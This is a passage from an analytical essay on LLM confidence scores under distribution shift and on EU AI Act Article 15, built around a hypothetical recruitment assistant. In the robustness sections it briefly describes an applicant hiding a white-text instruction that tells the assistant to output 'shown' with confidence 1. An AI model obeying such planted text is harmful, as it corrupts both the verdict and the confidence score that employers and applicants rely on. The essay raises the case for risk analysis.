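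Every method performed worse, though all remained somewhat useful. When a question has several right answers, the scores make the model look too uncertain. If there are $N$ equally likely right answers, each has a probability of only $1/N$, and repeated samples will differ. When a question is underspecified, the scores make the model look too certain. The models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

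Results for stated confidence depended heavily on the model. On questions with one right answer, stated confidence scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B. On questions with several right answers, it remained competitive for GPT-4.1, but its performance dropped sharply for Llama 3.3 70B. Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which may be better at detecting when a question lacks a detail.

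The recruitment assistant chooses between only two verdicts, which avoids much of the trouble with multiple right answers, but underspecified applications remain a problem. If an application mentions only "the safety course", the assistant may assume the higher level every time, and its confidence would then not indicate that someone should ask the applicant which level they mean.

### Three ways to fail on new data

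Researchers worried about distribution shift before large language models became common. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains language models to state their confidence, cites a 2019 study of image and text classifiers by Ovadia and colleagues for the point that confidence estimates may become unreliable when the data change. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) measures calibration on images with increasing levels of corruption, and on a language model that it fine-tunes on one set of science questions and tests on others.

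A shift can damage a confidence score in different ways. In the batch of 1,000 harder applications, the assistant gave 600 judgments a confidence of 0.95, and 10% of these were wrong. Suppose the company accepts judgments at 0.95 and refers the rest to a recruiter, then takes on three new clients with 1,000 applications each:

| Applications | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC | Accepted | Errors among accepted |
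|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test batch | 80% | 0.87 | 0.71 | 600 | 10% |
| Client A: confidence stays high | 55% | 0.87 | 0.70 | 600 | 30% |
| Client B: ranking breaks | 80% | 0.87 | 0.50 | 600 | 20% |
| Client C: threshold is off | 80% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 100 | 5% |

For client A, each confidence level has as many judgments as before, but the shares that are right have fallen to 70%, 40% and 10%. More confident judgments are still more likely to be right, but even the most confident are wrong 30% of the time, so no threshold can bring the error rate back to 10%. For client B, 80% of the judgments are right at every confidence level. Overall accuracy hasn't changed, but the score no longer helps to find errors.

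Client C's applications are no harder than the test batch, but the assistant gives them lower scores. Only 100 reach the 0.95 threshold, so recruiters have to review the other 900. A threshold of 0.80 would accept 600 judgments with the old error rate of 10%. If the scores were too high instead, too many errors would get through until the company raised the threshold.

These failures can also occur together. People can also deliberately construct inputs that distort a model's confidence, so a score that stays reliable under accidental shifts may still be easy to manipulate.

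### Confidence that stays high

In Wang and Zhang's results, Qwen3-30B, asked once for its confidence, answered 72% of questions correctly on TriviaQA and 35% on HotpotQA. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.25 to 0.58. If it was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence fell only from about 97% to 93% while its accuracy roughly halved.

Training can reduce miscalibration on unfamiliar questions without removing it. Even with Damani and colleagues' Brier reward, calibration was much worse on such questions. *CALIBER* trains models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning, then tests them on graduate-level science, trivia and the short factual questions of SimpleQA. It reports that calibration improved consistently on science and trivia, but its reliability diagrams still show gaps between confidence and accuracy. It treats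 SimpleQA separately, as a more extreme shift from the training data.

Recalibration can carry over to new data, but it sometimes makes the scores worse. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted its method on some languages and tested it on others. The ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities, and the Brier score was 0.14, compared with 0.17. Another version, which relied on token probabilities, had a low ECE on data like those used for fitting, but did worse than the raw token probabilities when moved between mathematics datasets. The researchers suspect that the relationship between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. Recalibration could therefore improve a provider's results on the test set but make the scores worse for a client whose data differ.

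*ChainUQ* (2026) tunes thresholds and a recalibration rule on validation data, then applies them unchanged to test questions. Its rule, which accounts for the consistency of the model's reasoning, improved both ranking and calibration over a baseline rule for most combinations of model and new question set. The improvement in ranking tended to be larger on harder sets, with a correlation of 0.71. However, the paper measures difficulty by how poorly the baseline ranked the answers, so a poor baseline result increases both the measured difficulty and the apparent improvement. Some correlation would therefore be likely anyway.

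### Rankings that break

Probes on hidden states have produced some of the worst results on new data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) trained simple probes and more elaborate detectors on Llama models, then tested them on a different dataset. Both kinds did little better than guessing, even when the two datasets contained similar question-answering tasks. The paper suggests that the detectors had learned features of the training dataset instead of a general sign of error.

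*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) examined hallucination detectors that use the activity of a small set of neurons. The researchers trained detectors on each of six subject areas and tested every detector on all six. The AUROC was 0.783 when detectors were tested on the area they were trained on, but 0.563 when they were tested on other areas.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that similar detectors, trained on three question sets using Gemma 3 4B, did better than chance in all six transfers from one set to another. This sounds more optimistic, but an AUROC of 0.563 is also better than chance, so the two papers don't necessarily conflict. The detector trained on biomedical questions had no neurons in common with the one trained on Google searches, which makes it hard to argue that both had found the same general mechanism.

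Training detectors on more varied data doesn't reliably make them work on a new dataset. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two question sets and tested them on a third, using each of the three sets as the test in turn. Only the test on trivia gave a clearly meaningful result. The paper concludes that neither its own method nor an ordinary linear probe transfers robustly when the datasets differ substantially.

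Detectors may also stop working when the model changes. *CHORD* (2026) trained detectors on the hidden states of one model and applied them directly to those of another. Their performance fell to near chance, even though the three models used all had about 8 billion parameters and hidden states of the same size. This isn't surprising, since separately trained networks needn't store information in the same way. A recruitment company that replaces its model should expect to retrain its detector.

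Other tests kept the model that reads the text and changed the model that wrote it, with much better results. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes detected errors in other models' long answers almost as well as in their own model's, with AUC typically falling by only 0.02 to 0.04. A company could therefore keep the same open model as the reader, with the same probe, when it changes the model that writes the verdicts. It would still have to test the probe on new kinds of application.

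### Thresholds that don't carry over

*Grounding Probes* (2026) also trains its detectors on the hidden states of a separate reader model. Their AUROC ranged from 0.837 to 0.943 on a new set of question-answering examples, but they did less well on dialogue and summaries. According to the paper, the default threshold was already somewhat off and was even less suitable for new data. The detectors' ranking could therefore still be useful once the company chose another threshold using labelled examples from the new data.

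In an early test, a confidence score that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia questions ranked arithmetic questions well by how likely the model was to answer them correctly, but it gave inaccurate probabilities. Recalibrating the score would have been enough to make it useful for arithmetic.

A new model from the same family can also require a new threshold. *The Origins of Stochasticity* tested open models and found that larger ones produced lower uncertainty scores. If the company upgrades to a larger model and keeps its old threshold, the assistant will probably accept more verdicts, whether or not the extra ones are correct. Conformal thresholds can fail for the same reason, because they assume that new cases resemble the calibration data, as *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* points out.

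The choice of method seems to carry over to other datasets better than the threshold does. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) studied models that locate the right button or field on a screen. For each of four open models, it ranked uncertainty methods on four datasets, from everyday interfaces to professional software. The average rank correlation between datasets was 0.79. A method that does well on one interface is therefore likely to be among the better ones on another, but its scores may be less accurate there and the same threshold may not work.

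### What shows up without labelled answers

Of the three invented clients, only client C would visibly change the confidence scores. The company would see that 100 applications reached 0.95 instead of the expected 600, and could investigate before anyone had checked a verdict. The applications might be harder, or the threshold might no longer fit, and the company would need some labelled answers to tell which.

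The scores for clients A and B are the same as those from the test batch, with 600 judgments at 0.95, 300 at 0.80 and 100 at 0.60, so no statistic computed from these scores alone could reveal the extra errors. Tomov and colleagues prove a similar result for a single question, where a model that is right and one that is badly wrong can produce the same answer probabilities.

The company can also monitor the applications. A new language, longer documents or unfamiliar certificates would show that the data have changed, but not whether the assistant has become less accurate. Some harmful changes, such as a new law that invalidates old forklift licences, leave the applications looking the same.

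Even without labels, a second model can provide some evidence of errors. Suppose it disagrees with the assistant on 30% of the accepted applications. Since the verdict can only be "shown" or "not shown", exactly one model is wrong in each of these cases. Their error rates on the accepted applications must therefore add up to at least 30%, so at least one model is wrong on 15% or more of them. The company wouldn't know which model made the errors. Agreement proves much less, because both models may apply the same false rule.

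Recruiters produce labels when they review referred applications, but these labels can be misleading. In the test batch, 35% of the assistant's verdicts on referred applications were wrong. For client A, about 68% would be wrong, and the company would almost certainly notice the increase if it recorded those verdicts. For client B, only 20% would be wrong, so the assistant would seem to have improved even though the error rate among accepted verdicts had doubled from 10% to 20%. Random checks of accepted verdicts, which adaptive thresholds also need, would reveal that increase.

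## What the EU AI Act means by accuracy and robustness

So far the recruitment company has been free to decide what to measure. It will also have to meet the legal standard of accuracy and robustness in Article 15 of the AI Act. The article sets no maximum error rate, prescribes no test and doesn't mention confidence scores or calibration.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, and the company might argue that checking for one licence is too minor a task to pose one. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and an assistant that judges applicants from their personal documents probably profiles them.

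### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Performance means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, according to the consolidated Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider specifies that purpose in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material.

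The company's brochure therefore helps to set the standard. If the company advertises an assistant for certificates from any country, an accuracy of 60% on foreign certificates counts against it. If the company sells the assistant only for domestic certificates, foreign ones fall outside the intended purpose, but the company must still consider foreseeable misuse in its risk management.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but it does not give providers a method for measuring either.

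Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) observe in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the provider chooses the metric. They also point to Annex IV, under which the technical documentation must give the overall expected accuracy and separate figures for the specific groups of people the system is intended for. An overall figure of 90% would therefore not be enough if the assistant does much worse for a group of applicants that the company means to serve.

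Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings, particularly when it interacts with people or other systems. For the assistant, a fault might be a scanner that crops the expiry date off a licence, and an inconsistency might be a CV and a certificate that give different years of issue. The provider must take organisational as well as technical measures, so a rule that recruiters phone the issuing body when documents conflict could count.

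The same paragraph mentions technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as an option, since the text uses "may" here and not "shall". For example, if the assistant loses its connection to a register of certificates, it could stop issuing verdicts and pass every application to a recruiter.

If a system continues to learn after release, the provider must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. For example, if the company retrains the assistant every month on the assistant's past verdicts, each wrongful rejection of an old forklift licence becomes another training example for the false rule. Even the adaptive threshold described earlier might count as continued learning because it moves after every case, but the Act has no definition that settles this.

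Feedback loops can also affect a system that never retrains. Applicants may find out which phrases get a "shown" and rewrite their CVs to include them, which changes the applications the assistant receives. Nolte and colleagues think providers may have to address such loops under paragraph 1, because they can reduce accuracy over time.

Paragraph 5 covers attacks by unauthorised third parties, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. An instruction to the model that an applicant hides in white text on a white page would probably come under this paragraph, while a blurred scan sent by accident would come under paragraph 4. Machine-learning researchers call resistance to both kinds of input robustness. Nolte and colleagues match the Act's "robustness" to non-adversarial robustness and its "cybersecurity" to adversarial robustness. The Act's two terms overlap,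 however, because the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 uses "cybersecurity" for accidental causes too.

### How much resilience, and for how long

Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as explaining what an "appropriate level" of robustness means, namely the highest possible level, even though "appropriate" sounds more lenient. They add that attackers are harder to control than ordinary faults, which may be why paragraph 5 requires only that systems be "resilient".

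Taken literally, their reading would put no limit on a provider's duty, because the company could always add another reviewer or refer more applications. But other articles limit the duty. Article 8 ties it to the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9 allows some risk to remain and provides for a balance between requirements. The duty most likely requires a provider to take the precautions that good practice offers and to have a reason for any it leaves out, though no court has yet had to decide the question.

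The meaning of "consistency" is equally open. Nolte and colleagues suggest it could mean low variance over time, so that accuracy shouldn't change much from month to month. Some variation in measured accuracy is unavoidable, and it is larger in small samples. If the assistant's true accuracy stays at 80% and recruiters check 100 random verdicts a month, the measured figure will fall between about 72% and 88% in 95% of months. With 1,000 checks, the range is about 77.5% to 82.5%. A company that checks only 100 verdicts could easily miss a real drop to 75%, or investigate an apparent drop that is only random variation.

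The Act doesn't define "lifecycle" either. Elsewhere it uses "lifetime", which might mean only the years in operation, while "lifecycle" might begin with design. The difference matters little for testing, because the Act exempts research and development before release unless the provider tests the system in real-world conditions. But the broader term suggests that a provider should plan for accuracy and robustness during design instead of first measuring them at the end.

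Article 15 also applies to the whole system, whereas most robustness research concerns models. The assistant consists of a document reader, a language model, a threshold and a screen for the recruiter. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. Article 15 offers only weak support for this, because the list of components they rely on is in its paragraph on cybersecurity and begins with "where appropriate".

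The provider also cannot calculate the system's overall accuracy from the accuracy of each component alone, because it depends on how their errors overlap. Suppose the document reader is right 98% of the time, the model is right 92% of the time, and an error by either makes the verdict wrong. Overall accuracy is about 90% if the errors are independent, but 92% if the document reader fails only on applications that the model would have got wrong anyway. The provider has to test the assembled system to find out its actual accuracy.

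### Robustness of what, and to what

Researchers have no single definition of robustness that the law could adopt. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) collects several, from insensitivity to errors in a model's parameters to stable text classification when words are swapped. A technical report on neural networks, adopted by the EU's standards bodies, describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system could do.

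Tamponi and colleagues therefore ask which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One network detected kidney cancer in tissue slides, and the researchers exposed it to six kinds of deliberate attack. The other detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and the researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams compared the AUROC before and after the attacks or the switch to American images, but neither test would have revealed the weakness that the other was designed to find.

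The choice of metric matters just as much. A common way to measure robustness is to subtract performance on disturbed data from performance on ordinary data. When the assistant moves from the test batch to client A, one of the invented clients from the previous section, its accuracy falls by 25 percentage points and its AUROC by 0.01. For client B, accuracy doesn't fall, but the AUROC drops by 0.21. The company could therefore use accuracy to report that its assistant is robust to client B's applications, and AUROC to report that it is robust to client A's. But the error rate among accepted verdicts rises from 10% to 30% for client A and to 20% for client B, so by that measure the assistant is robust to neither. Nolte and colleagues compare this danger to "fairness hacking", in which developers choose whichever measure of fairness makes their model look best.

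The error rate among the accepted verdicts is surely the most relevant of the three for a recruiter who relies on those verdicts, but Article 15 doesn't oblige the company to choose it.

These concepts fit AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, less well. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, recount an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The experiment had no single output to mark right or wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor proxies for an agent's performance, though robustness comes closest. The recruitment assistant avoids most of this difficulty because each verdict can be checked against documents,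 but it would face the same difficulty if the company let it write to applicants, search registers and arrange interviews on its own.

### What the Commission asked the standards bodies to write

The EU leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write those for the AI Act. The European Commission's instructions to them are the closest thing to an official explanation of Article 15. The current version is the *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025), dated 23 June.

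Under this request, accuracy means a system's capability to perform the task its provider designed it for. The Commission warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which it treats as one of several possible metrics. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants hold a valid forklift licence. A program that always outputs "shown" is right 90% of the time but can't do the job, because it identifies none of the 100 applicants without a licence. An assistant that classifies 85% of each group correctly has a lower statistical accuracy but identifies 85 of those 100.

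The standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics and levels, taking account of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The standards must also set out metrics for particular kinds of system where justified. These requirements seem to allow measures of how well a system detects its own errors, but the request doesn't mention any.

For robustness, the Commission only tells the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 15(4). Its general instructions for all ten areas of the request are more helpful, because they require standards to contain test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. Requiring the assistant to be "highly reliable" would not be objectively verifiable, but requiring an upper confidence bound on its error rate to stay below a declared figure would be, provided the standard also specified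 how to draw the sample.

The request also defines "state of the art" as a developed stage of technical capability, based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice in the field. It need not include experimental research. Temperature scaling, which developers have used for years, fits this definition much better than a probe introduced in 2026 and tested on three models. A provider may use the probe, but a standard is unlikely to require it. What counts as state of the art also changes over time, so precautions that are sufficient at release may no longer be so a few years later.

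Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned standards will be specific enough. Under the standardisation request, the standards may be general but should offer at least a range of technical options and, if possible, guidance on choosing among them. In late 2025, the draft standards on robustness dealt almost entirely with neural networks and did not distinguish between their uses. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards with domain-specific ones beneath them, and a public collection of tests to which providers could contribute.

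The Commission's research centre prefers a small number of general standards, with additions for single sectors only when strictly necessary. This approach would save time, since CEN and CENELEC have already missed two deadlines for the general standards and would need far longer to write a separate one for each high-risk use. It is harder to defend on content, because a provider of recruitment software can hardly work out from a general standard how many foreign certificates to test.

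### How a provider shows that it complies

Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a system meets the requirements. The company does this itself for the recruitment assistant. Among the uses in Annex III, an outside body can take part only in assessing biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, as the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirm. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in the law on that product, which often involves an outside body.

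In a self-assessment, the company checks its quality-management system, examines its technical documentation against each requirement, and confirms that it develops and monitors the assistant as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. No authority has to approve the assistant before sale, but the documentation must demonstrate compliance clearly enough for an authority to judge it later. Annex IV requires the test procedures, the metrics and signed test reports, among other things. Small and medium-sized firms may supply the information in a simplified form.

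If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission says in its answers to common questions about AI standards that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which would have to disprove conformity. Each standard has an annex mapping its clauses to the Act, so providers can see which requirements it does not cover.

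The standards are voluntary, but without them the company must show for itself that 90% accuracy is appropriate, that its tests cover the relevant disturbances and that its metrics suit the task. An authority might disagree on any of these points. If the company followed a cited standard, it could point to a procedure that the Commission has already reviewed. The resulting presumption of legal conformity doesn't make any verdict more likely to be right, and an authority could still rebut it with evidence that the assistant rejects valid old licences.

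A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Replacing the language model inside the assistant could easily qualify, because thresholds and probes carry over poorly from one model to another. A company that expects to change models every few months would benefit from describing in its first assessment how it will retest each one.

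### The postponed deadlines and the missing standards

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. According to its recitals, late standards and slow preparations by national authorities were among the main reasons for the delay.

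European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards missed their April 2025 deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management. The others, including those on accuracy and robustness, were still in development. The timeline gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date of the Digital Omnibus, but the Official Journal contradicts that date.

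The planned "AI trustworthiness framework", draft standard prEN 18229, covers accuracy and robustness. The numbering of its parts has changed, so older articles may give the wrong part number for a subject. A finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission's request to the standards bodies expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first duties apply, so the remaining drafts have little time left unless the Commission extends or replaces the request.

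If the company sells the assistant before 2 December 2027, the requirements apply only once the company makes a significant change to the design. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the market, so later customers can buy the same design under the old conditions. It suits machines better than language-model software, which providers change frequently. If the company intends the assistant for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant change.

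### Banks and medical devices

Other regulators have made similar demands for years. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 expects banks that set their capital using internal models to keep an inventory of all their models and monitor how they perform. People independent of the developers must challenge each model, whereas the AI Act lets the recruitment company assess its own work. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform in line with its intended use, and manufacturers must reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. High-risk AI in medical devices will have to satisfy both this regulation and the AI Act from August 2028. The 2026 amendment lets the Commission remove particular duties under the AI Act, possibly including those in Article 15, where product law already gives equal protection.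 The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

### What the supplier of the model owes

The recruitment company rents its model from a laboratory, which has its own duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires the laboratory to document the model, including its tests and their results, and to inform companies that build on it about its capabilities and limits. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". These providers must evaluate their models, including by simulating attacks. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and misuse.

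| | High-risk system | General-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main provisions | Article 15 | Article 53, Annex XI | Article 55 as well |
| Central duty | Appropriate accuracy and robustness for the intended purpose | Documentation and information for companies that build on the model | Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks, cybersecurity |
| Official guidance | Harmonised standards, mostly unfinished | Code of practice | Code of practice |
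| Presumption of conformity from that guidance | Yes, once the Official Journal cites the standard | No | No |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | August 2025 |

Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires a model to be accurate at any particular job. A laboratory can meet all its duties even if its model wrongly treats old forklift licences as lapsed. The recruitment company can't meet its Article 15 duty by citing the laboratory's compliance or the model's scores on general benchmarks, because that duty covers the finished assistant and its intended use. European Parliament Research reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

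A company that provides a high-risk system built on a laboratory's model will have some claim on the laboratory's help. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the company needs to comply. Under the amended Act, a breach of this duty can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, but it is hard to see how a company that just downloads such a model would obtain a written agreement.

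The article doesn't list what technical access has to include. A recruitment company could argue that it needs token probabilities to measure how reliable its assistant is. The laboratory could reply that repeated sampling and human checks are enough.

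## Can an uncertainty estimate show that a system is robust?

Article 15 lets the recruitment company choose its own metrics, so the company might offer its confidence score as evidence. An AI researcher and a legal scholar at the University of Groningen made a broad case for this in the year the Act became law. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, argue that developers of general-purpose models should have to build uncertainty estimation into training and evaluation. When such a model becomes part of a high-risk system, they expect the estimates to help with every requirement from Article 9 to Article 15:

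| Article | Proposed use of the estimates | Drawback listed |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Low confidence helps detect wrong answers | No guarantee of quality under distribution shift |
| 10, data quality | Detect poor data | Further steps needed, no guarantee |
| 11, technical documentation | Report calibration plots and errors | Developers may avoid the methods because of the computation |
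| 12, record-keeping | Log confidence for people to evaluate later | More to store and interpret, more energy |
| 13, transparency | Inform users how far to trust an answer | More computation and energy |
| 14, human oversight | Help a person spot errors or misuse | More computation and energy |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Detect errors and faults, especially on unfamiliar inputs | More computation and energy |

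The paper reports no experiments. Its one graph, which uses synthetic data, shows the quality of the estimates levelling off as computation grows. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova acknowledge that nothing guarantees the quality of an estimate, so wrong answers can still have high confidence. They also say that the estimates don't directly address bias.

Their table mentions distribution shift only under Article 9. Under Article 15 it lists only the cost. The warning about shift is at least as relevant to Article 15, because the use proposed under that article is to detect errors on unfamiliar inputs, where uncertainty estimates are least dependable.

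Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova's proposals for documentation and records are the easiest to accept. Any provider with a confidence score can publish a calibration plot and log the score with each verdict. Both are useful even if the score is poor, because the plot would show that. Their proposal about misuse is less convincing. They suggest that if someone tricked ChatGPT into writing fake news, an uncertainty estimate would prove that the output might be incorrect. But a model asked to invent a story may well give a high probability to every sentence.

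*Position: Ophthalmology as a Lens for Trustworthy GenAI in Europe* (2025) similarly argues that, in ophthalmology, calibrated confidence, detection of unfamiliar inputs and clear communication of risk can directly address the Act's requirements for transparency and reliability.

To get from "the assistant has a confidence score" to "the assistant is robust", the recruitment company needs five premises:

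1. The Act requires resilience to errors, not their absence.
2. The score separates wrong verdicts from right ones.
3. It still does so in the conditions of use.
4. A person or a program acts well on a low score.
5. An assessor can verify all this.

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova don't set out their case this way, but it depends on all five.

### Resilience to errors

Article 15(4) requires resilience to errors and allows fail-safe plans. Referring applications to a recruiter when the uncertainty estimate exceeds a threshold looks like one such plan.

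The premise probably holds, though no court has confirmed it. One could object that "errors" means disturbances, such as a blurred scan or two documents with conflicting dates, and that a resilient system should still reach the right verdict, not just flag the application. But the paragraph also covers errors within the system, which can naturally include a wrong verdict. And a fail-safe plan would have little purpose if the system always had to handle errors without help.

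An uncertainty estimate doesn't remove the separate duty to be accurate. In the harder test batch, the assistant got 800 of 1,000 judgments right. If the company refers the 400 judgments below 0.95 to recruiters, and they correct every error, employers receive 940 correct judgments, but the assistant itself is still only 80% accurate. Declaring 94% alone would credit the software with the recruiters' work, so the company should declare both figures and explain how it obtained them.

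### How many errors the score catches

Those 400 referred judgments include 140 of the 200 errors. If the company had picked 400 judgments at random, it would have expected to find 80 errors. Using the score therefore catches 60 more errors for the same amount of reviewing, but the 60 errors it misses still reach employers.

Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for confidence scores and concluded that they reach at most about 0.85. They estimate that even at 0.85, using the score to eliminate hallucinations reduces the system's usefulness by about 28%, because the system also has to withhold correct answers.

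Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova describe the ideal as 0% confidence for every wrong answer and 100% for every right one. With such a score, an assistant that chooses between two verdicts could correct every error by switching its answer whenever confidence was 0%, for example from "shown" to "not shown". A perfect error detector would thus be a perfect classifier, and nobody should expect to get one by adding a score to a model that is right 80% of the time.

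Fail-safe plans needn't catch every error, but it matters which errors they miss. If the false rule about old forklift licences produces confident rejections, the 60 uncaught errors may disproportionately affect people who hold those licences. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova mention face recognition, which has been less accurate for people with darker skin, and say that wrong predictions there should have low confidence. The company has to test whether its own system's wrong predictions have low confidence for each group of applicants.

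### Whether the score survives the disturbance

Robustness describes how well a system performs when conditions change. A confidence score can support a claim of robustness only if the score stays reliable under the new conditions, which the company has to test. For two of the three invented clients discussed earlier, the error rate among accepted verdicts doubled or tripled while the scores looked the same as before.

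If the assistant states its own confidence, an attacker could manipulate that too, by hiding an instruction in white text on an application to output "shown" and a confidence of 1. If the assistant complied, both the verdict and the confidence score meant to check it would be unreliable.

The company can still test the score against particular disturbances. For example, it could blur the scans in 1,000 checked applications and run them again. Suppose that wrong verdicts rise from 200 to 350, and all the original errors remain. If 140 of the 150 new errors fall below the threshold, the safeguard has offset most of the effect of the blurring. If only 20 do, the assistant is fragile and the score has helped little. The share of new errors below the threshold seems more informative here than a change in ECE or AUROC, although the company should also count how many correct verdicts it now refers.

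Such a test covers only the disturbances someone thought of. Gardhouse and colleagues call the performance of AI agents "jagged", meaning that an agent can match or exceed people at some tasks and fail dramatically at others. When competence is that uneven, a list of test conditions will have gaps. Rules that don't rely on the model's confidence can provide some protection. For example, the system can refer every certificate whose type isn't on an approved list.

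Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova also say that models with uncertainty estimation are often more robust. This may be true of ensembles, because averaging several models can improve the answers. But a score that the company computes after the verdict can't make the system more robust. Temperature scaling, for example, changes the confidence but not the verdicts.

### What people do with a warning

Suppose the score works and a doubtful application reaches a recruiter. The benefit now depends on what the recruiter does.

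Steyvers and colleagues tested how warnings affect people who use a model's answers. They showed 179 participants explanations that models had begun with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The wording strongly affected how likely people thought an answer was to be right. The researchers then simulated an honest model by keeping only the responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's token-based confidence. In those responses, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

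In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to give their own answers, and these did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so recognising a doubtful answer did not mean they knew a better one.

Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects. Recruiters should do better, since they can read the documents or phone the issuing body. The study also used older models and verbal warnings, so it doesn't show how people respond to a displayed number such as 0.62. It still gives the company a reason to measure what its recruiters do with flagged applications before assuming that they correct any errors.

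The assumption makes a large difference. If recruiters correct only half of the 140 referred errors, 130 wrong verdicts reach employers, and accuracy after review is 87% instead of 94%. If they also wrongly overturn 5% of the 260 right verdicts referred to them, accuracy falls to 85.7%. Most of the improvement over the assistant's own 80% is then lost, even though the uncertainty score is as good as before.

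The Act addresses part of this problem. Under the human oversight rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limitations and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of this attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. However, a recruiter who knows about automation bias can still accept a system's verdict without checking it, especially when tired.

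Showing recruiters the score might even make this worse. If they used to glance at every verdict and now skip those marked 0.95, they will miss some of that group's 60 errors that they would have caught before. The company could test this by comparing recruiters who see the score with others who don't.

The design can reduce the dependence on recruiters' attention by having software automatically refer every verdict below the threshold. The software can also hide the assistant's verdict until the recruiter has reached one independently. This removes the temptation to agree and gives the company a label for its records that the assistant didn't influence.

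An employer that finds 400 reviews too expensive might still weaken the safeguard by lowering the threshold to 0.80. Only 100 applications would then go to recruiters, and 150 errors would go out unreviewed. A provider that cites the threshold as a safeguard should therefore either prevent employers from changing it or state in the instructions what happens when they do.

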